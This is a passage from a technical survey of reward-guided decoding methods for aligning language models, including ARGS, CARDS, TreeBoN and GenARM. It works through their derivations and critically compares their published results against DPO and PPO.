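Practical methods therefore take shortcuts. DeAL (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) treats decoding as a search guided by a heuristic. The base model extends each candidate before the heuristic, which can be a reward model, scores it. A short extension saves computation, but unless it reaches the end of the answer, the reward model still scores an unfinished answer.

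Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) generates the continuations with a different model, one that has already been through alignment training such as DPO, because a guided answer will not continue as the unguided base model would. After token A, it will probably reach the ending worth 2. Continuations from an aligned model reflect this, but their average reward is somewhat too high because it leaves out the KL penalty for steering towards that ending. In the example, continuations from the tilted distribution average 1.76 after A, while the exact correction is 1.43. The larger drawback is that someone has to train the aligned model first, and much of the appeal of guided decoding is avoiding that training.

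### Learning a value function

The simulations can also happen in advance. A value function is a model that takes an unfinished text and predicts the reward of the finished one. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) trains such a model, called a prefix scorer, in one of two ways.

In CD-FUDGE, named after Yang and Klein's method, the base model writes complete answers, a whole-answer reward model scores them, and the prefix scorer learns to predict the final score from each point in the answer. CD-Q instead trains the prefix scorer to satisfy the Bellman identity from reinforcement learning, which requires the value of an unfinished text to equal the average value after one more token. The actual reward sets the value of a complete answer. CD-Q can train on answers from any source, but it needs the base model to supply the next-token probabilities. Rashid and colleagues, who used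 CD-FUDGE as a baseline, note that the two variants perform similarly.

Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, also learn a value function from the frozen base model's answers. They argue that freezing the model makes training more stable. PPO trains its value function alongside the language model, so each has to adapt to changes in the other, whereas a frozen language model gives the value function a fixed target. They report results comparable to best-of-128 with less computation per answer.

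A value function of this kind predicts the average reward, so it would score A and B equally and give each 50%. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on the guidance strength λ. A model trained to predict the exact correction, which changes with λ, would be correct at only one value of λ.

The value function is less portable because it predicts how one particular base model will finish a text. Rashid and colleagues point out that Controlled Decoding needs new sample answers and retraining for every new base model, whereas a prefix-trained reward model depends only on the preference data. The value function also learns from the reward model's scores, so it reproduces the reward model's mistakes and adds its own prediction errors.

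### Scoring only complete segments

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, keep the ordinary reward model and change the points at which it scores the text. Their method, CARDS, builds on the idea that a language model is fairly sure of the next token in the middle of a phrase and much less sure at the start of a new one. It measures this uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is low when a few tokens dominate and high when many are plausible. CARDS works as follows:

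1. The base model writes until the entropy of the next token reaches a threshold, or until the segment hits a length limit such as 32 tokens.
2. The reward model scores the whole text so far, including the new segment.
3. If the score meets a target, CARDS keeps the segment. If it falls short by d points, CARDS keeps it with probability e^(−λd) and otherwise discards it.
4. After a rejection, the base model writes a new segment from the same point.

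In the main experiments λ was about 1.4, so a segment that left the text's score one point below the target had a 24% chance of being kept. The target rises as the answer grows, because longer fragments score higher on average. Li and colleagues recommend setting the entropy threshold so that an answer has five to ten segments.

CARDS derives the exact correction for a whole segment, then replaces the average of e^(λr) with the plain average reward, and that average with the reward model's score. The second substitution is critical because it assumes that a whole-answer reward model behaves like a value function at the end of a complete segment. This is a weaker assumption than the one ARGS makes, which must hold after every token. The acceptance rule is also approximate, because it keeps every segment that meets the target and gives no extra weight to those far above it.

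Where the boundaries fall seems to matter. When Li and colleagues processed four prompts at once, they had to end all four segments together, based on the average entropy. The average reward fell from 12.17 to 9.74, and GPT-4's rating from 7.66 to 7.48. Entropy itself may matter less than ending at a sensible place. Ending each segment at a full stop got a slightly higher rating from GPT-4 (7.80) than the entropy rule, but needed about 55% more runs of the base model.

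Chunk-level beam search, a related method, divides answers by length, without regard to meaning. The version that Lin and Zhang use as a baseline keeps six unfinished answers, extends each with six alternative chunks of up to 30 tokens, and uses a reward model's scores to select among them. Chunks of fixed length will often end mid-sentence, which CARDS tries to avoid.

### Do segment scores predict final scores?

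Li and colleagues tested their assumption on HH-RLHF in two ways. They first shortened the replies and measured how accurately the reward model distinguished preferred replies from rejected ones. Accuracy was closest to that for full replies when the cuts fell at segment boundaries. They then compared the scores of fragments with those of the full replies, and found a strong correlation for fragments that ended at a segment boundary. The correlation grew stronger as the fragments got longer.

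Qiu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the scores of partial and finished answers. They used the same reward model and entropy threshold (3) as Li and colleagues, on answers of up to 192 tokens. They compared each answer's final score with the score of its first third, and with the score of the text up to the last segment boundary before that point. The correlation was only slightly stronger when the text stopped at the boundary.

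The two results conflict less than they appear to. Li and colleagues' correlation covers replies to many prompts. If some prompts attract higher scores than others regardless of the reply, the scores of fragments and full replies will correlate even when the reward model can't tell a good opening from a bad one. Guided decoding only compares texts that answer the same prompt. Qiu and colleagues made that comparison, but for a single prompt, which is too few to support a general conclusion. Li and colleagues' accuracy test also compares replies to the same prompt, but the two replies in an HH-RLHF pair often differ a great deal, so telling them apart is easier than choosing between two similar segments.

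The correlation may also be weak because much of an answer's final score depends on what comes after the first third, in which case no method could predict it well from the opening. In the example, even the exact correction can't predict whether the reward after token A will be 0 or 2. Neither group ran a proper test, which would have the base model finish each fragment many times and compare the fragment's score with the average score of the finished answers.

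Qiu and colleagues' other experiment is more informative because it tests whether scores for fragments help choose which ones to continue. Their method, TreeBoN, generates 128 openings, each a quarter of the maximum length. It keeps the best 32, writes four continuations of each, and repeats the process until the answers are complete. A whole-answer reward model then picks one of the final 128. TreeBoN generates as many tokens in total as best-of-128, so any improvement has to come from dropping the right fragments. When an ordinary reward model selected the fragments, GPT-4 preferred TreeBoN's answer to that of best-of-128 between 51% and 53% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a tie.

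### Reading the correction off an aligned model

TreeBoN did better with a different signal. For each fragment, Qiu and colleagues add up

log( π_DPO(token) / π₀(token) )

over its tokens, where π_DPO is a version of the base model after DPO training. The reason this can work follows from the formula for P_λ(h). Dividing both sides by π₀(h) and taking logarithms gives

log( P_λ(h) / π₀(h) ) = λ · V_λ(h) − log Z

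The left-hand side is the sum of these log-ratios for a model that matches the tilted distribution perfectly. The right-hand side is the exact correction times λ, minus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. In the example, the log-ratio is 0.19 for A and −0.24 for B. The difference, 0.43, equals the difference between their exact corrections at λ = 1. A perfectly aligned model thus contains the forecast that a whole-answer reward model lacks, and a DPO-trained model contains an approximation of it.

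With this signal, TreeBoN's win rate against best-of-128 rose to 62% for answers of up to 384 tokens, but for answers of up to 768 tokens the advantage disappeared with one of the two DPO models tested. The DPO model was trained on preferences from the ordinary reward model, so the improvement at 384 tokens probably reflects a better way of scoring fragments rather than better information about what people like. TreeBoN also gives earlier tokens more weight, which the derivation doesn't call for, but this made no measurable difference (a win rate of 62.1%, against 61.5% with equal weights).

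The signal can only compare fragments of the same length, and it requires a DPO-trained model. If that model is as large as the base model, developers could use it to write the answers instead. The approach becomes attractive when a small model can score each token for a much larger one, and GenARM trains its autoregressive reward model to do this.

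## How does GenARM learn a reward for each next token?

GenARM's autoregressive reward model is itself a language model. Xu and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability it gives to a token as that token's reward. Writing π_r for the reward model, the reward of a whole answer is the sum over its tokens:

r(x, y) = log π_r(y₁ | x) + log π_r(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π_r(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

This sum equals log π_r(y | x), the log-probability of the answer. If π_r gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, their rewards are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22, and the answer's reward is −2.30. No token can have a positive reward, but this isn't a problem because only differences in reward between answers matter.

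An autoregressive reward model has nearly the same architecture as a whole-answer reward model, but it keeps the language model's original output layer. This adds about 2% to the number of parameters in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models that Xu and colleagues used. With this layer, a single run of π_r scores every token in the vocabulary.

Unlike the ordinary loss, the new form also restricts how a reward can be spread over an answer's tokens. The probabilities π_r assigns at each step must add up to one, so a token's reward can rise only if the rewards of its alternatives fall.

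### The training loss and DPO

On preference pairs, the loss for GenARM's reward model is the average of

−log σ( β_r · [ log π_r(y_w | x) − log π_r(y_l | x) ] )

where β_r is a fixed scale that the developers choose. DPO's loss looks very similar once its terms are regrouped:

−log σ( (1/λ) · [ log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) ] − (1/λ) · [ log π₀(y_w | x) − log π₀(y_l | x) ] )

The GenARM and DPO losses both start from the gap between the log-probabilities that the model being trained gives to the preferred and rejected answers. The factors β_r and 1/λ convert this gap into a difference in Bradley-Terry reward. Unlike GenARM, DPO then subtracts the base model's gap, so its loss depends only on how much training has changed the gap.

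For example, suppose the base model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −110 and the rejected one −100. Both methods start training from a copy of the base model and use a scale of 0.1. In the table, "gap" means the preferred answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's.

| | DPO | GenARM |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at the start of training | −10 | −10 |
| Base-model gap that the loss subtracts | −10 | none |
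| Loss at the start | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| Gap that corresponds to a 73% preference | 0 | +10 |
| Gap in the final distribution over answers | 0 | −10 + 10 = 0 |

The last row assumes that GenARM multiplies the two models' probabilities for whole answers, which adds their log-probabilities. Under that assumption, DPO and GenARM target the same tilted distribution when their scales are equal and the guidance strength is 1. DPO takes the base model into account during training, while GenARM does so when it generates the answer.

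GenARM's loss contains no base model, so π_r isn't tied to a particular one. Earlier methods get the same flexibility by guiding a large model with the difference between a small model's log-probabilities before and after tuning. This keeps the reference term, so they have to run the untuned small model as well as the tuned one. GenARM doesn't need the untuned model.

Because GenARM leaves out the reference term, its reward is a language model's plain log-probability, which depends heavily on how predictable and how long an answer is. Before training, a 100-token answer will usually score far below a 50-token one, whatever their quality. DPO subtracts the base model's log-probability, which falls with length in much the same way, so most of the effect cancels. In GenARM, training on the preference pairs has to remove the effect, and with limited data some of it may remain.

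### Combining the two models

To choose a token v after the text h, GenARM multiplies the base model's probability by the reward model's probability raised to the power λ:

probability of v ∝ π₀(v | h) · π_r(v | h)^λ

GenARM then divides each token's score by the sum of the scores over the vocabulary and samples the next token. Before the division, the logarithm of the score is log π₀(v | h) + λ · log π_r(v | h). This is the general form of guided decoding, with log π_r(v | h) as the token's reward.

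Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and reward-model probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. At λ = 1 the products are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. Dividing each by their sum, 0.30, gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1.

| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
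| 4 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

C has a higher reward than A, but its probability does not change at λ = 1. A token's probability rises only if π_r assigns it a higher probability than the average π_r assigns to all candidates, weighted by their base probabilities. Here that average is 0.30, which is also the probability π_r assigns to C.

Because the two probabilities are multiplied, a token's product stays close to zero if either model gives it a probability close to zero. Averaging the two distributions would give 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and would let through any token that one model strongly favours. *TARo* (2026), a later method for reasoning tasks, prints GenARM's rule as a weighted sum of probabilities, although its own procedure combines logits, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities. It also replaces the fixed λ with a small trained network that sets the balance between the models at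 each token. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) and *UniARM* (2026) keep GenARM's form of reward and extend it to several preferences at once.

Values of λ are hard to compare between methods. GenARM's training fits β_r · log π_r, not log π_r itself, to the Bradley-Terry model. On HH-RLHF, Xu and colleagues used β_r = 0.05 and λ = 1. One point of Bradley-Terry reward then corresponds to 20 nats of log π_r, so the guidance strength is 20 on the scale of an ordinary reward model. GenARM therefore does not necessarily steer more gently than ARGS, even though its λ is 1 and that of ARGS is 1.5. In other experiments, β_r was 0.5 for a helpfulness reward model and 0.01 for a harmlessness one, so λ = 1 would mean a strength of 2 for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness.

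Because GenARM's reward has no reference term, it could also make the output less varied without adding any information about human preferences. If π_r were an untrained copy of the base model, decoding at λ = 1 would square and renormalise the base probabilities, turning 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. With DPO's log-ratio as the reward, an untrained copy would change nothing. Some of GenARM's effect on the text could therefore come from sharpening the base distribution rather than from learned preferences. Comparing GenARM with the base model at a lower temperature would help to separate these effects.

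### Any reward can become a log-probability

Xu and colleagues prove that requiring rewards to be log-probabilities excludes nothing important. Their proof uses the fact, which Rafailov and colleagues also used for DPO, that adding an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preferences nor the tilted distribution. They therefore only need to show that every reward r has an equivalent reward that is a log-probability.

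The proof takes a few lines. Let

C(x) = log Σ e^(r(x, z)), with the sum over all possible answers z

and define a new reward r̂(x, y) = r(x, y) − C(x). Since C(x) depends only on the prompt, r̂ is equivalent to r. The numbers e^(r̂(x, y)) are all positive and add up to one, so they form a probability distribution over answers. Any such distribution is a product of next-token probabilities, which is the form an autoregressive reward model needs.

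In the three-answer example from the start, the rewards were 0, 1 and 2. The sum of their exponentials is 1 + 2.72 + 7.39 = 11.11, and C, the logarithm of that sum, is 2.41. Subtracting C from each reward gives −2.41, −1.41 and −0.41, which are the logarithms of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Multiplying 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 by the base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and renormalising gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, the tilted distribution at λ = 1.

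Each class of equivalent rewards also has only one such distribution. If log π₁ and log π₂ differed by f(x), then π₂ would equal π₁ · e^(f(x)). Both distributions must sum to one, so f(x) must be zero. The same argument works for rewards of the form β_r · log π_r at any positive β_r.

The sum C(x) must be finite. If answers can be arbitrarily long, there are infinitely many of them, and the sum is infinite for any bounded reward. The corresponding sum in DPO avoids this problem by weighting every answer by its base-model probability. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that such a weighted sum converges whenever the factor multiplying the base probability has an upper limit. GenARM's sum needs a maximum answer length, which any real system has.

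### Token rewards as advantages

Because the distribution is unique, the rewards of whole answers also determine the reward of every token. If each whole answer has weight e^(r/β_r), then π_r(v | h) is the total weight of answers that begin with h followed by v, divided by the total weight of all answers that begin with h. A token therefore scores well if it leads to many good answers or to a few excellent ones. An ideally trained π_r accounts for possible continuations, which the standard loss doesn't require a whole-answer reward model to do.

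Xu and colleagues describe this with a concept from reinforcement learning. The value of an unfinished text is the future reward expected from it if the best possible strategy writes the rest. The advantage of a token compares two quantities: the expected reward after choosing that token, and the value before the choice. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the best strategy maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. If α sets the size of the bonus and π* is the best strategy, then

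advantage of v after h = α · log π*(v | h)

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) used this equation in *Contrastive Preference Learning* to learn a strategy directly from preferences. They wrote the probability of each preference in terms of summed advantages, then replaced every advantage with α · log π. Without a discount on later steps, the result is GenARM's loss, with α in place of β_r. They tested it on simulated robot manipulation, but the derivation applies to any sequence of decisions. On this reading, β_r · log π_r(v | h) measures how choosing v affects both immediate reward and all later reward.

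The derivation assumes that people judge a sequence by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best ones, rather than by the reward collected along the way. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two paths in a task where every step loses one point. Both paths take two steps, so they collect the same reward of −2. One makes the best possible progress and has a regret of 0, while the other goes the wrong way and has a regret of 4. Most people would prefer the first. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that regret described actual human preferences better than collected reward did.

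This assumption makes no difference for chatbot answers. Knox and colleagues show that the two accounts predict the same preferences when both sequences start from the same point, every action has a fixed result, and both sequences run to their end. Two complete answers to one prompt meet all three conditions, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. Each answer's regret is then the value of the prompt minus the answer's reward, and the prompt's value is the same for both answers. In maximum-entropy form, with rewards scaled by β_r, that value is the theorem's constant C(x). The advantage reading therefore assumes nothing about people beyond the Bradley-Terry model, and the evidence that people judge by regret gives GenARM no additional support. That evidence would matter if annotators compared unfinished answers.

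### What limited data leaves open

The theorem shows that a suitable π_r exists for every reward, but training may not find it. Hejna and colleagues prove that their loss recovers the right strategy given an unlimited number of preferences. However, they note that with a finite dataset, many strategies can reach the same minimum of the loss, including some that give high probability to actions that never appear in the data.

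Training can make both answers less likely because the loss depends only on the gap between their log-probabilities. Suppose a preferred and a rejected answer both start at −100. Training can open a gap of 40 by raising the preferred answer to −60, by lowering the rejected one to −140, or by lowering them to −130 and −170. The loss is the same in all three cases, but in the third, the probability that both answers lost has gone to texts that nobody compared.

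This affects guided decoding because π_r scores every token in the vocabulary at every step, including tokens that lead to text unlike anything in the preference data. The base model provides some protection, since a token to which it assigns very low probability stays unlikely at moderate λ. Starting π_r from a competent language model presumably helps too, though neither protection is part of the theorem.

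Hejna and colleagues also prove that log-probabilities trained in this way are the correct advantages for some reward function, however little data there is. So the token rewards of a poorly trained π_r are consistent with one another, though they may consistently favour the wrong tokens.

To illustrate the token rewards, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness preferences and coloured the words by reward in two replies about dealing with people who disagree. "Respect" and "kind" got high rewards in the harmless reply, and "ignore" and "cruel" got low ones in the harmful reply. These rewards are what one would hope for, but they come from a single pair of replies. Since the reward is a log-probability, "cruel" might also score low simply because it is unexpected there. Showing how much training changed each word's log-probability would have been more convincing.

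### Normalising at every token

Even with a perfect π_r, GenARM's sampling would have an error. The theorem concerns the distribution obtained by multiplying the two models' probabilities for complete answers and normalising once. GenARM multiplies their probabilities for each next token and normalises at every step, which generally gives a different distribution.

An example with two-token answers shows the difference. Suppose the base model and the reward model both assign a probability of 0.5 to each of the first tokens A and B. After A, both models assign 0.5 to each of endings 1 and 2. After B, the base model assigns them 0.9 and 0.1, while the reward model assigns them 0.1 and 0.9. The table uses λ = 1.

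| Answer | Base model | Reward model | Product | Tilted distribution | Token-wise rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ending 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 37% | 25% |
| A, ending 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 37% | 25% |
| B, ending 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 13% | 25% |
| B, ending 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 13% | 25% |

The tilted distribution begins with A about 74% of the time. The token-wise rule does so only 50% of the time, because both models give A and B equal probability at the first step. The rule cannot account for the fact that the two models favour different endings after B. The ending the base model would usually write has a low reward, and the high-reward ending is unlikely under the base model.

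The exact correction from the previous section shows what is missing. For an autoregressive reward model it equals

log π_r(v | h) + (1/λ) · log E[ π_r(rest of the answer | h + v)^λ ]

up to an amount that is the same for every candidate, where E averages over the ways the base model might finish the answer. GenARM uses the first term and drops the second. In the example, the average is 0.5 after A and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 after B, and 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.18) is 74%. This is also where the advantage reading falls short. The reward π_r gives to B would be right if π_r wrote the ending alone, since it would choose the good ending 90% of the time. Under joint control, the good ending comes up only half of the time.

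The same error can distort the length of an answer. Suppose all answers to a prompt deserve equal reward, so that the tilted distribution is the base model. After "Yes", the base model stops half of the time and otherwise writes one of nine longer answers. Under the theorem, the constant reward gives each of the ten answers a probability of 0.1, so π_r stops with probability 0.1. At λ = 1 the token-wise rule would then stop only 10% of the time, rather than half the time. The effect may be much weaker in practice, because a real π_r starts out as a model that has learned when to stop. DPO's log-ratio would avoid the effect, because it is zero for every token when all rewards are equal.

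Adding a DPO model's log-ratio to its own base model's log-probabilities, at the strength used in training, recovers the DPO model's next-token distribution. This distribution is already normalised, so the token-wise rule is exact. That exactness is lost with other guidance strengths or base models, so the log-ratio isn't a general solution.

### How large is the error?

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, measured the gap for a related method. They combine several language models, each trained by reinforcement learning on a different reward, to predict what training on a mixture of those rewards would produce. Like GenARM, their method adds log-probabilities and normalises at every token. The two distributions are related by an exact formula:

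whole-answer probability = token-wise probability × (product of the normalisers at each step) / Z

In the two-token example, the first normaliser is the same for all answers, but the second is 0.5 after A and 0.18 after B. Weighting token-wise samples by these numbers restores the 74%.

The test used 64 sampled answers to each of 16 prompts, with up to 96 tokens per answer. The token-wise distribution was 0.62 nats from the whole-answer one with two rewards, and 2.72 nats away with eight rewards and stronger guidance. But reweighting the samples changed the average reward by at most 0.03 standard deviations. In all six settings, it also moved the distribution further from the models that reinforcement learning produced. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that normalising at every token isn't what limits their method.

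This is only partly reassuring for GenARM. The test used models all trained from the same 0.6-billion-parameter base model, and it used log-ratios, which keep the reference term. GenARM multiplies in a whole second language model, so its normalisers may vary more between texts. The estimate of the largest distance is also rough, because the 64 weighted samples at that setting were equivalent to only about seven unweighted ones.

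Loula and colleagues found that the correction can matter a great deal. They generate Python code, database queries and molecules under rules that a program can check. Choosing each token by the rules alone can leave a draft with only low-scoring continuations. Their method works on several drafts in parallel, much like *Agentic Monte Carlo*, and weights each draft by its normalisers. This weighting was one of three components that improved accuracy. The normalisers probably vary much more under strict rules than under human preferences, because a single wrong token can ruin a program, while a clumsy phrase usually doesn't ruin a chatbot's reply.

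GenARM could use the same correction, because each step already computes the normaliser. But it would have to generate several drafts per answer, and much of its appeal is that it generates only one. Neither paper tested GenARM, so the size of its error is unknown. In Xu and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's replies to those of ARGS, which suggests that the token-wise rule is good enough to be useful. These comparisons don't measure how close the rule comes to the tilted distribution.

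## How does the quality compare with RLHF and DPO?

To substitute for RLHF, reward-guided decoding has to compare well with models trained with RLHF or DPO, not just beat an unguided model. The published comparisons seem to contradict one another. ARGS did at least as well as PPO and DPO in the paper that introduced it, but lost heavily to DPO in the GenARM paper, where GenARM did about as well as DPO. Much of the disagreement comes from who judged the answers and how well the PPO and DPO models were trained.

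### ARGS against PPO and DPO

Khanov and colleagues made this comparison with OPT models and the Stanford preference data, not with LLaMA-7B and HH-RLHF. The base model was a fine-tuned OPT with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained one copy with PPO, using a 350-million-parameter reward model, and another with DPO. ARGS-greedy left the base model unchanged and used the same reward model to guide decoding, with k = 10 and λ = 2.

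| Method | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS-greedy | 5.98 | 0.322 | 0.390 |
| PPO | 5.88 | 0.247 | 0.264 |
| DPO | 5.65 | 0.096 | 0.372 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward lead of 0.10 over PPO means a 52.5% chance that a person prefers the ARGS reply, and a lead of 0.33 over DPO means a 58% chance. Khanov and colleagues reasonably call the rewards of ARGS and PPO comparable. The comparison with DPO is less fair, because ARGS decoding and PPO training both used the reward model that scored the replies, while DPO did not.

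DPO's diversity score of 0.096 means that more than half of the short token sequences in a typical reply were repeats, so something probably went wrong in training. One possible cause is the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 100 times the rate Xu and colleagues used for a similar loss, following the recipe of the Tulu 2 models. That gap is large, even allowing for the higher rates that smaller models tolerate.

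PPO may have been undertrained too. It ran for one pass with the default settings of a public toolkit, whereas Khanov and colleagues chose the λ and k that gave ARGS the highest average reward.

The ARGS paper also reports that GPT-4 rated ARGS better than or equal to PPO in 72.33% of cases. This is 217 out of 300, so the comparison probably used 300 prompts, as the one on HH-RLHF did. PPO would then have won 83 times, and ARGS would have won less often than that only if more than 134 of the 217 were ties. That many ties is unlikely, so ARGS almost certainly won more of GPT-4's comparisons than this PPO model did.

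### Four guided methods against DPO

Xu and colleagues ran their main comparison on HH-RLHF with the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B that Khanov and colleagues had released. They trained two copies of this model on the same preference pairs, one with DPO and one as GenARM's reward model. They trained both for one epoch at the same learning rate using LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. For ARGS, they used the released whole-answer reward model and the original settings. They then used each method to generate replies of at most 128 tokens to 300 test prompts, and GPT-4 compared the replies.

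DPO and GenARM are well matched for comparison because they learn from the same data, start from the same weights and have almost the same loss. The main difference is whether the learned preferences go into the model that writes the answer or into a second model that guides it.

In the table, the score is the win rate plus half the tie rate. The last column gives the score's 95% interval, based on only 300 prompts.

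| Method against DPO | Win | Tie | Lose | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.44% | 4.89% | 70.67% | 26.89% | 22–32% |
| Transfer Q* | 31.00% | 5.44% | 63.56% | 33.72% | 29–39% |
| CARDS | 37.89% | 8.11% | 54.00% | 41.94% | 37–47% |
| GenARM | 48.00% | 6.89% | 45.11% | 51.44% | 46–57% |

ARGS, Transfer Q* and CARDS all lost to DPO by more than chance can explain. GenARM also beat each of them directly, with 65% wins and 26% losses against ARGS, 66% and 28% against Transfer Q*, and 55% and 40% against CARDS.

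Methods did better the less they relied on a whole-answer reward model to judge unfinished text, which fits the theory. Transfer Q* is meant to score finished answers, but to save time Xu and colleagues had it generate only 20 more tokens for each candidate, so its reward model was usually scoring unfinished text too.

### Why the verdicts on ARGS differ

The gap between 72.33% and 24.44% is partly due to ties, which only the first figure includes. ARGS won or tied 29.33% of its comparisons with DPO on HH-RLHF, which is still far below 72.33%.

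The two tests also compared ARGS with different methods. GPT-4 judged it against PPO in the first and DPO in the second. Khanov and colleagues compared ARGS with DPO only on automatic measures, mainly the score from the reward model that guided ARGS.

The base model also changed, from a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT to a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, as did the preference dataset. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

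The HH-RLHF result is the better guide to how ARGS compares with DPO. GPT-4 was not involved in choosing the tokens, and the DPO model shows no sign of the failure seen in the OPT version. Poor settings probably don't explain ARGS's loss to DPO, since Khanov and colleagues had tuned λ and k for this base model and reward model.

### Does GenARM match DPO?

Xu and colleagues conclude that GenARM matches and slightly outperforms DPO, with a win rate of 48.00% ± 0.33 against DPO's 45.11%. This lead is less secure than the small error bar makes it look. An error of 0.33 points is equivalent to one prompt out of 300, but the standard error from sampling 300 prompts is about 2.9 points for a win rate near 50%.

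The small error bars probably measure how much GPT-4's verdicts varied when it judged the same 300 pairs repeatedly. If it judged them three times and counted 143, 144 and 145 wins for GenARM, the mean would be 48.00% and the standard deviation 0.33. The figure for ARGS, 24.44% ± 0.19, also fits counts of 73, 73 and 74. Error bars of this kind don't show how much the result would change with 300 different prompts.

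With the larger uncertainty, GenARM's score against DPO could plausibly be from 46% to 57%, which is consistent with a small disadvantage, a tie or a moderate lead. "Matches" is reasonable if it means that the test found no difference, but "slightly outperforms" overstates the result. Confirming a 1.44-point lead would take roughly 4,300 prompts. The interval also excludes variation between training runs, and another DPO run on the same data would produce a somewhat different model.

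GenARM also nominally gave the reward twice as much weight as DPO did. It used a guidance strength of 20, while the DPO model was trained with a scale of 0.1, which corresponds to a strength of 10. A DPO model with a weaker KL penalty might have scored higher or lower. To find out which method gives better quality for a given departure from the base model, researchers would have to compare them at several strengths and measure the KL divergence each time.

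GPT-4's instructions also probably favour fuller replies, because they include depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria alongside helpfulness and harmlessness. A 128-token limit may also cut off replies from a method that tends to produce long ones. Testing more prompts wouldn't remove either effect.

A second experiment gives the claim some independent support. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used it to guide Tulu2-7B. The opponent was the DPO version of Tulu2-7B that the model's developers had released, so its quality didn't depend on a rival's training run. The test was AlpacaEval 2, in which an automatic judge compares replies to 805 prompts. GenARM came out ahead of DPO, both directly and when each played against the original Tulu2-7B. When GPT-4's replies were the reference, the two were about level.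 (The same paper has results with larger base models.)

GenARM beat best-of-16 in a direct comparison, but best-of-16 had the higher length-corrected win rate against GPT-4's replies on AlpacaEval. Xu and colleagues think this is because best-of-16's replies were much shorter than GPT-4's and the correction favours shorter replies. They may be right, but it means that the ranking of two methods can depend on which third model supplies the reference answers.

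### How good were the trained opponents?

Rashid and colleagues compared PARGS with DPO on three datasets and with PPO on one. PARGS is their version of ARGS, with a reward model trained on unfinished replies. They scored the replies with a different reward model from the one that guided PARGS, so the average reward is more informative than in the ARGS paper. The base models were GPT-2 Large for summarising Reddit posts, a 7-billion-parameter Llama for HH-RLHF dialogue and Zephyr-7B for UltraFeedback.

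| Task and opponent | Unguided reward | PARGS reward | Opponent's reward | GPT-4: PARGS wins, ties, loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, PPO | −0.11 | 2.36 | 2.41 | 56%, 0%, 44% |
| Summaries, DPO | −0.11 | 2.36 | 0.81 | 59%, 1%, 40% |
| Dialogue, DPO | −1.42 | −0.88 | −0.79 | 27%, 14%, 59% |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | −0.18 | 0.21 | −0.57 | 65%, 7%, 28% |

PARGS beat DPO on two datasets and lost clearly on the third. It is hard to draw a general conclusion about guided decoding from these results, because the DPO models varied so much. On UltraFeedback, DPO scored lower than the base model with ordinary top-k sampling, which makes it a weak baseline. On the summaries, DPO was 1.6 points behind PPO, whereas Rafailov and colleagues had found DPO slightly ahead of PPO when summarising Reddit posts. Rafailov and colleagues used larger models, but such a wide gap in the other direction still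 suggests a poor DPO training run.

DPO did improve the dialogue model, raising its reward by 0.63 points, and PARGS lost to it on this task. DPO's reward was only 0.09 points higher than PARGS's, which corresponds to a 52% chance of winning, but GPT-4 preferred DPO's reply more than twice as often as PARGS's. Either GPT-4 detected a real difference that the scoring model did not, or GPT-4 favoured something that people did not favour in the training data.

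For DPO training on this task, Rashid and colleagues list the same LLaMA-7B checkpoint that Xu and colleagues used. PARGS scored 34% against DPO, counting ties as half a win, which is about the same as Transfer Q* in the GenARM paper. The comparison is loose because the two DPO models came from different training runs and PARGS used a much smaller reward model than GenARM. Still, both papers found that methods that score unfinished text with a single number fell well short of DPO on HH-RLHF.

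Rashid and colleagues also collected human judgements on UltraFeedback from six evaluators who did not know which method had produced each reply. PARGS won 12 of 20 comparisons with DPO, tied 5 and lost 3. If the two were equally good, an imbalance at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The evaluators agreed with GPT-4, but they were comparing PARGS with the DPO model that had scored below its own base model.

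Best-of-10, which also doesn't change the model's weights, had a higher average reward than DPO on all three datasets. In GPT-4 evaluations, best-of-10 beat PARGS on dialogue and UltraFeedback, while PARGS was slightly ahead on the summaries. A developer who wants to avoid training should therefore compare guided decoding with best-of-N as well as with DPO.

### The evidence on PPO

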